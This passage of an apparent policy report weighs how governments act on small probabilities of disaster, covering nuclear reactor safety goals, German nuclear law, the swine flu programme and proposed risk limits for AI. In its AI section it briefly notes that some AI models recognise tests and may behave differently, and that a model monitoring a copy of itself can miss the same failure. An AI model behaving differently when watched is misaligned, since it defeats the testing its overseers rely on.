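The NRC then asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but found the study's range of error "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They advised the NRC not to rely on absolute probabilities without adequate data, and criticised it for doing too little about small leaks and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the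 study's executive summary, the part that politicians and the public had read. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry-side reply, argued that the average risk estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that the margins of error were too small, by a factor of 13.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation escaped. A small leak and human error had caused the accident, as Rasmussen's work suggested they might.

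American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one melt in that time was 2% if Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, and 0.04% if the rate was one in a million, as officials had expected. A single accident cannot establish a rate, but this one was 50 times more likely on Rasmussen's estimate than on the officials' figure.

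Even Rasmussen's estimate may have been low. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone melted five reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl had a design that Rasmussen did not study, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

Manufacturers' estimates were much worse. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency at less than 1 in 400 trillion. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff thought a shutdown system would fail about 1 time in 1,000, and its adviser Stephen Hanauer called the company's estimate "nonsense". In 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days.

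### American safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the NRC spent years deciding how safe a reactor should be. Its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* sets out the two numerical goals in the resulting 1986 policy. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The Reactor Safety Study put an American's chance of dying in any accident at about 1 in 1,600 a year, so the first goal limits the risk from a reactor accident to roughly 1 in 1.6 million a year.

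Few people can check such a number directly, so NRC staff use simpler benchmarks. Serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The 1986 policy also proposed that a large release of radiation should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

A reactor does not lose its licence for missing these goals. By law the NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, a standard with no numerical threshold. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the risk calculations were too uncertain for the goals to serve as licensing requirements. Staff mostly use the goals to judge whether existing rules are good enough, and whether an improvement beyond adequate protection would reduce risk enough to be worth considering. An upgrade that cut the chance of core damage from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year would clearly qualify. The NRC would then have to show that the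 benefits justified the cost. American regulators therefore use a probability threshold to decide which of these improvements to examine, and cost-benefit analysis to decide which to impose.

The numerical goals limit each person's risk but not the size of a disaster. If every American faced a 1-in-1.6-million risk each year, the goal would be met whether about 200 people died annually in separate accidents or a single event killed everyone once in 1.6 million years. In 1980 the NRC's independent safety committee suggested giving extra weight to accidents with many early deaths by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC left this out of its final goals. It also set no goal for contaminated land, and decided against a new policy on such losses even after Fukushima.

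The rules are now changing. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In it, he criticized the agency for protecting Americans from remote risks with too little regard for the downsides of such caution. In March 2026 the NRC published an optional licensing route called Part 53. Under this route, the design must keep the radiation dose from certain standard accidents below 25 rem for a person who spends two hours at the edge of the site, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). That is roughly what an American receives from natural sources in 80 years. For other accidents, companies propose their own risk measures and targets, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and probabilistic risk assessment becomes central to the application.

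Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports a 553-page proposal to revise the licensing rules more broadly. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors. In November it announced that the safety committee would focus on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The argument for these changes is mainly that the country should accept a different balance between risk and cheap power, and it does not depend on a new estimate of how often reactors melt down.

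### Kalkar and the risks that citizens must bear

German law dealt with the same uncertainty without numbers. In the 1970s a farmer who lived within a mile of a planned fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar sued to stop it. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the builder took every precaution that current science and technology required. A lower court doubted that parliament had given enough guidance on such a dangerous reactor.

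Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It reasoned that if the state had to rule out every danger with absolute certainty, it could hardly permit any technology. The court held that officials must prevent harm as far as "practical reason" can foresee it, and that all citizens must bear the remaining uncertainty as part of living in society.

The court ruled that officials could accept only a lower probability of an accident when the possible harm was worse, as in the break-even formula, but it did not express the threshold as a percentage. It added that parliament must reconsider its original decision if new developments call it into question, and must act if the responsible politicians judge that dangers have become probable.

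The reactor never operated, even though the court had ruled in its favor. The builders finished it in 1985, but the state government refused the final permit, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

### The German phase-out

In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

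German reactors had not become more dangerous in those months. The government's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May 2011 that they were better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima had been. A separate ethics commission, which recommended the phase-out, acknowledged that Fukushima had changed people's perception of the risks but not the risks themselves. Some of its members thought a nuclear disaster too terrible to weigh against other harms. Others did weigh it, and concluded that Germany had safer alternatives to nuclear power.

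In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the nuclear phase-out law (*Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar*). It held that parliament could respond to Fukushima even without new evidence about the danger in Germany. But it found that some companies deserved compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion.

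The larger costs came from replacing the electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened from 2011 to 2017 if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output, and put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

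Suppose a Fukushima-scale accident in Germany would cost €200 billion, roughly in line with official Japanese estimates for Fukushima itself. By the break-even formula, these figures imply that closing the reactors would be worthwhile if it prevented an accident with a yearly probability of at least 1.5% to 4%. Germany closed ten reactors in the period studied, so the chance of a severe accident at each would have to be at least about 1 in 670 to 1 in 250 a year. Even the lower figure is well over 1,000 times the American guideline for a large release.

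Supporters of the phase-out can reply that it also reduced nuclear waste and the danger of sabotage, and that €200 billion is too low a loss to assume for a densely populated country. If the loss were ten times as large, the minimum probability would fall to between 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 2,500 a year. Chernobyl and Fukushima together account for four large releases in about 20,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, which is within that range. So a voter who greatly feared a nuclear disaster, and who thought German reactors no safer than the world average, could defend the decision. It is much harder to defend if one accepts the Reactor Safety Commission's view of German plants. Acting on a small probability can itself kill people, in this case gradually and without a noticeable disaster.

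### Igniting the atmosphere

The developers of nuclear weapons had to consider a small probability of a far worse outcome. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. Hans Bethe checked the calculations and soon concluded that this would not happen.

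In a 1959 article based on an interview with Arthur Compton, who had overseen the early research, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account, insisting that the physics had ruled the danger out and so there was no probability to calculate. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues had found that burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, which supports Bethe. But they also recommended further work because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

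If Compton did use that threshold, it was cautious by ordinary expected-value reasoning. A three-in-a-million chance of killing 2.3 billion people amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War caused on an average day. Someone who expected the weapon to shorten the war would stop it because of that risk only if they gave great weight to future generations or to extinction itself.

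A calculation that finds a disaster impossible may also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) express the real probability as

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument that disaster is impossible has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a 1% chance of happening if it is. The total risk is then 1 in 100,000, over three times Compton's supposed limit. Such flaws do occur. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million tonnes' worth because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The chance that an AI developer's reasoning is wrong similarly limits how much an estimate of one in a billion should reassure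 anyone.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind argues that this attitude shaped the wider war on terror, including the invasion of Iraq.

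The doctrine is flawed because it requires treating a 1% chance like a certainty. Mueller and Stewart assumed that a nuclear explosion in Manhattan would cause a $5 trillion loss. A 1% chance of that loss would justify spending up to $50 billion on a measure certain to prevent it, while a certain loss would justify spending up to $5 trillion. Sunstein objects that the response can carry its own risks. An invasion also has at least a 1% chance of going terribly wrong, so a government following the doctrine would have to treat that outcome as certain too, and would be required both to invade and not to invade.

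The doctrine makes more sense as a rule for when to investigate. The CIA's director flew to Pakistan to press for action, and the Pakistani authorities detained and questioned the scientists. This response to a 1% chance of a nuclear attack took few resources, and officials could stop if they found nothing. The invasion of Iraq was expensive and irreversible, and the nuclear programme that officials had warned about did not exist.

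### Nuclear-style limits for AI

Some researchers want regulators to set a maximum acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that developers should have to show that the yearly risk is very low, as nuclear operators do, and that the limit for human extinction should be much stricter than the one for a meltdown. The German court's rule in Kalkar also implies a stricter limit for extinction.

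Current estimates are far above such a limit. The 12% from Saeri and colleagues' survey, which assumes pragmatic precautions, works out at roughly 3% a year, or 30,000 times the American guideline for a large release from a reactor. Even the lowest tournament forecast, 0.01% by 2030, would be more than ten times one in a million a year. Because the estimates differ so much, the result would depend mostly on who bore the burden of proof. Developers probably could not release a frontier model at all if they had to show that they were below the limit, but regulators could rarely stop a developer if they had to show that it was above.

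Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a highly advanced AI. In 2025 Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones in four games. For one fixed gap in ability, they estimated the overseer would succeed about 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the game. These results are useful evidence about oversight, but they don't measure the probability of losing control of civilisation.

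Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) make a more cautious proposal, that companies state how much risk is acceptable and use that to decide which capabilities require stronger safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on tests of those capabilities, because the risk estimates are not yet reliable enough. The NRC reached a similar compromise in 1990, even though it had far better data.

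Reactors are much easier to assess than AI models. Engineers know what each part of a reactor is for, and they have failure data from thousands of similar pumps and valves. Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A reactor design can also stay in use for decades, while developers replace frontier models within months. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor, but neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to release a frontier model.

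Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems, argues that engineers have to define where and how a system will operate before they can analyse its hazards. A general-purpose model has no such definition, because people can use it for almost anything. Opponents of heavy regulation object to the nuclear model because they think licensing made reactors so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more coal. The German figures on air pollution suggest how harmful that could be.

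These objections count heavily against a legal limit of one in a million, but less against using event trees to find weaknesses. An analyst could trace how a novice might use a model to make a virus: whether the model refuses, whether the company notices, and whether the laboratory work succeeds. Separate tests could provide evidence about each step, even if nobody trusted the overall probability calculated from them. AI safeguards can also fail from a common cause. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may miss the same problem, just as one fire can disable two pumps. General Electric's 1-in-400-trillion estimate is a good reason not to let developers alone decide how safe their products are. Regulators could begin to collect the missing failure data by requiring incident reports.

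Cristian Trout (2024) proposes adapting the Price-Anderson Act, rather than the safety goals, to AI. Frontier developers would have to pay for catastrophic harm up to a cap, even if they had not been careless, and carry insurance for it. Insurers would have a reason to investigate the risks and charge reckless companies more. But the original Act needed public money because insurers could not price a disaster without past cases to draw on, and they would have the same difficulty with AI. No insurance pool could compensate anyone for human extinction, so the proposal is better suited to disasters that most people would survive.

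## What does pandemic preparedness show about acting before disaster?

Officials who plan for pandemics have a record of past disasters, which the first nuclear regulators lacked. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg cite a historical review that found ten definite influenza pandemics in 250 years, at intervals of 10 to 49 years. That is about a 4% chance each year of a pandemic, mild or severe. But officials can't tell from the record whether a particular new virus will cause the next one. In 1976 the US government had to make that judgement within weeks.

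### Thirteen sick soldiers

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the decision and was written for the health secretary who inherited its consequences. In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency for infectious disease, found that he had swine flu, which normally infects pigs. Tests eventually identified thirteen cases and suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Investigators found no spread between people outside Fort Dix.

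The virus resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Many specialists also believed a pandemic was due, because the last few had come about eleven years apart.

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a number at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of injecting it, but got no answer. The CDC's director, David Sencer, had already discussed a stockpile with his staff. They rejected it because the vaccine took two weeks to work, and they feared that air travellers would spread the disease across the country faster than that.

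Sencer then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. He proposed spending $134 million to vaccinate 213 million people in three months, and wanted a decision within two weeks because manufacturers had to secure the eggs in which they grew the vaccine.

When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how probable a pandemic was, an official replied that the probability was unknown. Mathews reasoned that it must be greater than zero, and that this was enough to justify acting because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a 2% or 5% risk had not been worth the money. That same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. Yet some of the advisers may have had in mind one small probability that a pandemic would occur and another that it would repeat 1918. If each was 2%, the chance of both was 1 in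 2,500.

On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected to the programme. Nobody did, though Alexander had not been invited. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and within three weeks Congress had voted the $135 million he requested.

Mathews argued that any risk above zero justifies a national programme, a view pmanen rejects. But the programme was cheap enough to be defensible at fairly low odds of an epidemic. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. If vaccination had prevented half that loss, the break-even probability would have been $135 million / $3 billion, or 4.5%, which is within the range of the advisers' private guesses.

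### Why the experts would not give odds

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg explain that many of the doctors kept their estimates to themselves partly because they thought it unprofessional to express a judgement they could not call scientific, especially to laymen, who might misunderstand a precise figure. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the senior health official in Washington, were proud of having refused to give Ford a figure.

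Some of the experts later gave anonymous estimates for the study by Schoenbaum and colleagues, which used the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. Schoenbaum and colleagues found that, if the chance of an epidemic was 10%, offering the vaccine to everybody would not give the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. In a Gallup poll published at the end of August, only 53% of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated. The study came out on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began, too late to influence the plan.

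The refusal to give odds also made it hard to change course. In July, after months without new cases, Ford asked whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling, but there was no stated estimate to lower, and Ford continued the program. A government that justified an AI law by a "non-zero" risk would have the same problem, because almost no evidence could show that the law had become unnecessary.

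### Insurance, vaccination and paralysis

By the summer the programme also needed a new law. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, mainly because they feared the cost of defending them against huge numbers of baseless claims. The manufacturers had produced 100 million doses in bulk but would not bottle them without insurance. Congress saw little reason to help drug companies when the disease had apparently vanished.

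Then, at the beginning of August, newspapers reported deaths among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu was considered a possible cause for four days. By the time the CDC ruled it out, a bill was well advanced, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Under it, people harmed by the vaccine would claim against the federal government, which could recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. Congress had stalled until an outbreak of a different illness, now called Legionnaires' disease, made the danger of swine flu vivid.

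More than 40 million civilians received the vaccine in the ten weeks after 1 October, twice as many as in any previous flu season. In November, doctors in Minnesota reported that some vaccinated patients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. Early figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely. The risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people.

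Those risks would have been minor in a pandemic, but there was no pandemic. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to answer Alexander's question before they started, by saying what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. They also thought that Sencer should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it. Only the manufacturers faced the two-week deadline. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and announced that mass vaccination would begin if a second outbreak reached a given size.

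This plan would have preserved option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. But people would have had less protection when the second outbreak came. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months, but an epidemic can do a lot of damage in that time.

The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed more than 60,000 Americans. As a rough illustration, suppose that in a similar pandemic, vaccinating 40 million people beforehand would save 4,000 more lives than starting after the second outbreak, but that the vaccine would kill 20 people. Early vaccination would then save more lives than it takes, on average, if the chance of a pandemic is above 20 / 4,000, or 0.5%. The lowest of the advisers' usual guesses was 2%.

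So the case for waiting was weaker in March than it looks in hindsight. But officials did not know then that the side effects would be so rare. This calculation also leaves out the people who were paralysed and survived, and the damage to public trust. By December, after a year in which almost nobody had caught the virus, the chance of a pandemic may well have been below 0.5%. A rule made in advance would have let officials stop earlier without appearing to panic.

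In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the programme they had run. They argued that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and they put the direct cost at less than $500 million in 2005 dollars. But they accepted that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserved serious debate.

Legislators could separate preparation from use in AI policy too. They might pay for testing laboratories and draft emergency powers now, but let officials use those powers only after a specified finding, such as that a model helps novices make a dangerous virus. This is harder with data centres meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American AI, because most of the money is spent before anyone knows whether Europe needs them.

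### Preparing for the next pandemic

The next American legislation also followed a warning. By the end of 2005 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed fewer than 100 people, all in Asia, but about half of the patients with confirmed infections had died. That November President George W. Bush published a national influenza strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress provided about $6 billion over the following months, largely for vaccine production, antiviral drugs and stockpiles.

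Congress also dealt with the dispute over legal liability that had delayed the 1976 programme. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 allows the health secretary to protect companies from most lawsuits over emergency vaccines and drugs. It is a conditional law, meaning that its heavier powers take effect only when a stated event or finding occurs. The secretary must find either an emergency or a "credible risk" of one, and the Act does not define that risk as a percentage. In March 2020 the secretary settled most of the liability question with a declaration, whereas the 1976 dispute had lasted for months.

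In 2006 the US Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop medicines that are meant for emergencies and may never have an ordinary market.

In 2003 SARS, a new coronavirus disease, killed almost 800 people after China concealed its early spread. Governments then revised the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report outbreaks. Since 2007 governments have had to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. They must also maintain laboratories and surveillance, but the regulations contain no penalties for countries that don't comply. Only about a fifth of countries reported that they had the required capacities by the original deadline of 2012.

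Another strain of swine flu did cause a pandemic in 2009, but it was milder than many had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) wrote during the pandemic, in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic*, that officials must act while the threat still looks modest, and so must weigh a small but almost certain harm from their measures against a possible disaster.

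### How likely is a severe pandemic?

Researchers have since estimated the yearly odds more carefully. In 2021 Marco Marani and colleagues analysed epidemics from the previous four centuries. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at about 2%, and of one as intense as that of 1918 at between 0.3% and 1.9%, depending on the period. The risk-modelling company Metabiota estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 at 2.5% to 3.3%.

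If the years are independent, a 2% annual risk means an 8% chance of at least one disaster over a four-year term of office, 18% over a decade and 55% over a civil servant's forty-year career. A politician can therefore reasonably expect to leave office before a disaster happens.

The estimates are uncertain for reasons that also matter for AI. People travel more than they did for most of the historical record, and more of them live close to livestock, but they also have antibiotics and vaccines. A laboratory accident or an engineered virus would not follow the old pattern at all. Still, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) cites expert evidence that another pandemic is not a matter of "if", while there is no comparable agreement about an AI catastrophe.

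Governments had a strong economic case for preparing before Covid, even without knowing the precise odds of a pandemic. In 2016 an international commission set up after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa proposed spending $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. It put the expected loss from pandemics at more than $60 billion a year, so the programme would break even if it prevented 7.5% of that loss. Governments did not fund preparedness on that scale.

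The United States even let some of its existing preparations decline. The CDC's emergency grants to state and local health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, before adjusting for inflation. The government distributed most of the N95 masks in the national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and largely failed to replace them.

### The wrong pandemic

In October 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both later had high death rates from Covid-19.

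Before Covid, British officials considered a pandemic likely and potentially devastating, but they prepared for influenza. In the 2017 public risk register, they estimated that pandemic flu could kill up to 750,000 people and that another new infectious disease could kill up to 100. Covid killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) examines how ready the country was. Its central finding was that the government had prepared for the "wrong pandemic", according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The main plan dated from 2011, and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid arrived. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that they had never rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

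According to NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations in England, the inquiry also found that the government had relied too heavily on a single reasonable worst-case scenario and had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. A scenario in which an illness sweeps through the population leaves out any effective government action, so it can help a planner decide how many mortuaries to provide but cannot help a minister decide whether to close the borders or start testing.

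Mark Sedwill, a former cabinet secretary, described another misuse. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that he told the inquiry ministers were slow to take decisive action partly because they concentrated too much on how likely the worst case was. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week for a better estimate faces four times as many.

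The inquiry recommended that planners use a wider range of scenarios. This is good advice for AI, where a government could easily prepare for one well-known scenario, such as a chatbot that helps a terrorist, and be unready for a different failure. But a country cannot build every stockpile that the scenarios would require, so it still has to judge which dangers are likely enough to justify the cost of preparing for them.

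### Factories for vaccines that may fail

Vaccine makers normally wait for trial results before they build a factory, because most candidates fail. In a pandemic, waiting wastes months. With at-risk investment, a government pays for the factory before anyone knows whether the vaccine works.

Suppose each vaccine candidate has an independent 20% chance of success, and a factory costs $2 billion. Having a factory ready for at least one successful vaccine ends the pandemic sooner and saves $100 billion. The first factory has an expected benefit of $20 billion. The second matters only if the first vaccine fails, so its expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.2 × $100 billion, or $16 billion.

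| Factories built | Chance that at least one vaccine works | Expected benefit of the last factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $20 billion |
| 2 | 36% | $16 billion |
| 5 | 67% | $8.2 billion |
| 11 | 91% | $2.1 billion |
| 12 | 93% | $1.7 billion |

The government should build eleven vaccine factories, because a twelfth would cost more than its expected benefit. The $22 billion programme has an expected benefit of $91 billion, even though at least ten of the factories will turn out to be unnecessary if one successful vaccine is enough for everybody, and auditors may call them waste.

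The chance of success is lower if the candidates can fail for the same reason, as two reactor pumps can in the same fire. Suppose there is a 25% chance that no vaccine can work against the virus, while each candidate still has a 20% chance overall. Eleven factories then give only about a 73% chance of success. A government should therefore spread its money across different vaccine technologies.

The economists Michael Kremer, Susan Athey, Christopher Snyder and colleagues used a more detailed model to advise governments during Covid. In 2021 they estimated that the capacity to vaccinate 3 billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course. Manufacturers were charging between $6 and $40 a course. A company that earned such a small share of the benefit would build much less capacity than the world needed, so governments had good reason to pay for more.

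The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. It backed six main Covid-19 vaccine candidates, two from each of three technologies, and by October its budget had reached about $18 billion. It paid several companies to manufacture doses while trials were under way. Pfizer took no government money for development but had an advance order worth $1.95 billion.

American regulators authorised two of the six vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. They authorised a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022. Regulators elsewhere approved the other two, but American regulators never authorised them. The programme's target was 300 million doses by January 2021, but the companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Development was still fast, since earlier vaccines had nearly always taken at least several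 years. Oliver Watson and colleagues later estimated that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use.

Warp Speed is a good precedent for backing projects that will probably fail. It is a poor precedent for acting on a small chance of disaster, because by May 2020 the disaster was certain and only the remedy was in doubt, as in the oracle story from the Europe 2031 scenario. A government that keeps factories ready before a pandemic must also multiply the expected benefit by the chance that one occurs. With a 2% yearly risk, the $91 billion expected benefit falls to about $1.8 billion a year.

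Acting before a disaster can still be worthwhile. Rachel Glennerster, Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan calculated in 2022 that the world should spend $60 billion immediately on vaccine capacity and supplies, and $5 billion a year afterwards. They expected this to produce a net gain of more than $400 billion. The investment would be useful against many viruses, so nobody would have to guess which one was coming. An equivalent for AI is harder to find, although laboratories that can test many kinds of model, or backup systems for hospitals and power grids, may come close.

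### The laws that followed Covid

Before Covid, the EU relied on a 2013 decision, adopted after the 2009 pandemic, that let governments share information and buy medical supplies together. In late 2022 it adopted stronger regulations. The Commission can now formally recognise an EU-wide public health emergency and must draw up an EU preparedness plan. Member states must report on their own preparations every three years.

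Under a companion regulation, the Council can then activate emergency powers for up to six months, with a possible extension. The Commission can buy vaccines and other supplies on behalf of member states, monitor shortages and draw up an inventory of production facilities. Like the American liability act, these laws are conditional and set no minimum probability. The heavier powers become available only in an emergency, so legislators could agree on them without first agreeing on how likely an emergency was.

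The global response took longer. Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it cannot bind any country until countries ratify it. Countries are still negotiating an annex on how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. African governments insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits have equal weight.

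Even a pandemic that killed millions of people did not produce a working treaty within six years. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that a lack of consensus was still preventing the Pandemic Agreement's implementation on 2 November 2026. Negotiators now aim to finish the agreement's annex by the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

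### Did governments respond to estimates or to disasters?

Most of these laws followed an outbreak, although not always a large one.

| Law | What came first |
|---|---|
| US vaccine liability law, 1976 | Fort Dix, then the deaths in Philadelphia |
| International Health Regulations, revised 2005 | SARS, 2003 |
| US emergency medicine laws, 2005–06 | Bird flu in Asia, but no pandemic |
| EU decision on health threats, 2013 | The 2009 influenza pandemic |
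| EU health-emergency regulations, 2022 | Covid-19 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Covid-19 |

Legislators in these cases did not wait for the probability of a pandemic to pass a stated level. The American laws of 1976 and 2005–06 are the best evidence that legislation does not require a likely disaster, because Congress acted on a warning. But those laws only funded drugs and vaccines and changed who paid for injuries. Governments closed schools and businesses only once the virus was spreading, so the record contains no example of a country drastically reordering its economy for a pandemic that was merely possible.

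Funding for preparedness was less durable than the legal powers. In 2022 President Joe Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. In 2024 EU governments cut €1 billion from the health programme they had enlarged during Covid, to help pay for other priorities. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The first two vaccines that Warp Speed delivered had used mRNA technology.

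Stockpiles expire and laboratory staff must be paid every year, so each new government has a chance to cut the funding. The American liability act needed almost no money between 2005 and 2020 and was ready when Covid came. That durability is another reason to accept a lower probability of disaster as grounds for a cheap law than for a research programme. An economy rebuilt around AI would need new spending every year, and voters would have to keep supporting it through long periods in which nothing went wrong.

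## How reliable are the probability estimates for AI?

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to show whether the risk is above or below a particular break-even probability. Every published figure is a judgement, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The estimates do show that many well-informed people think the danger is far from negligible.

### What the main studies asked

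The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on AI and other threats, and 80 "superforecasters", most of whom had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants made forecasts, read one another's arguments and revised their answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

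In spring 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptics initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. After eight weeks the estimates were 0.12% and 20%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap. One sceptic nevertheless thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying called for the same policy response, because both were far too high.

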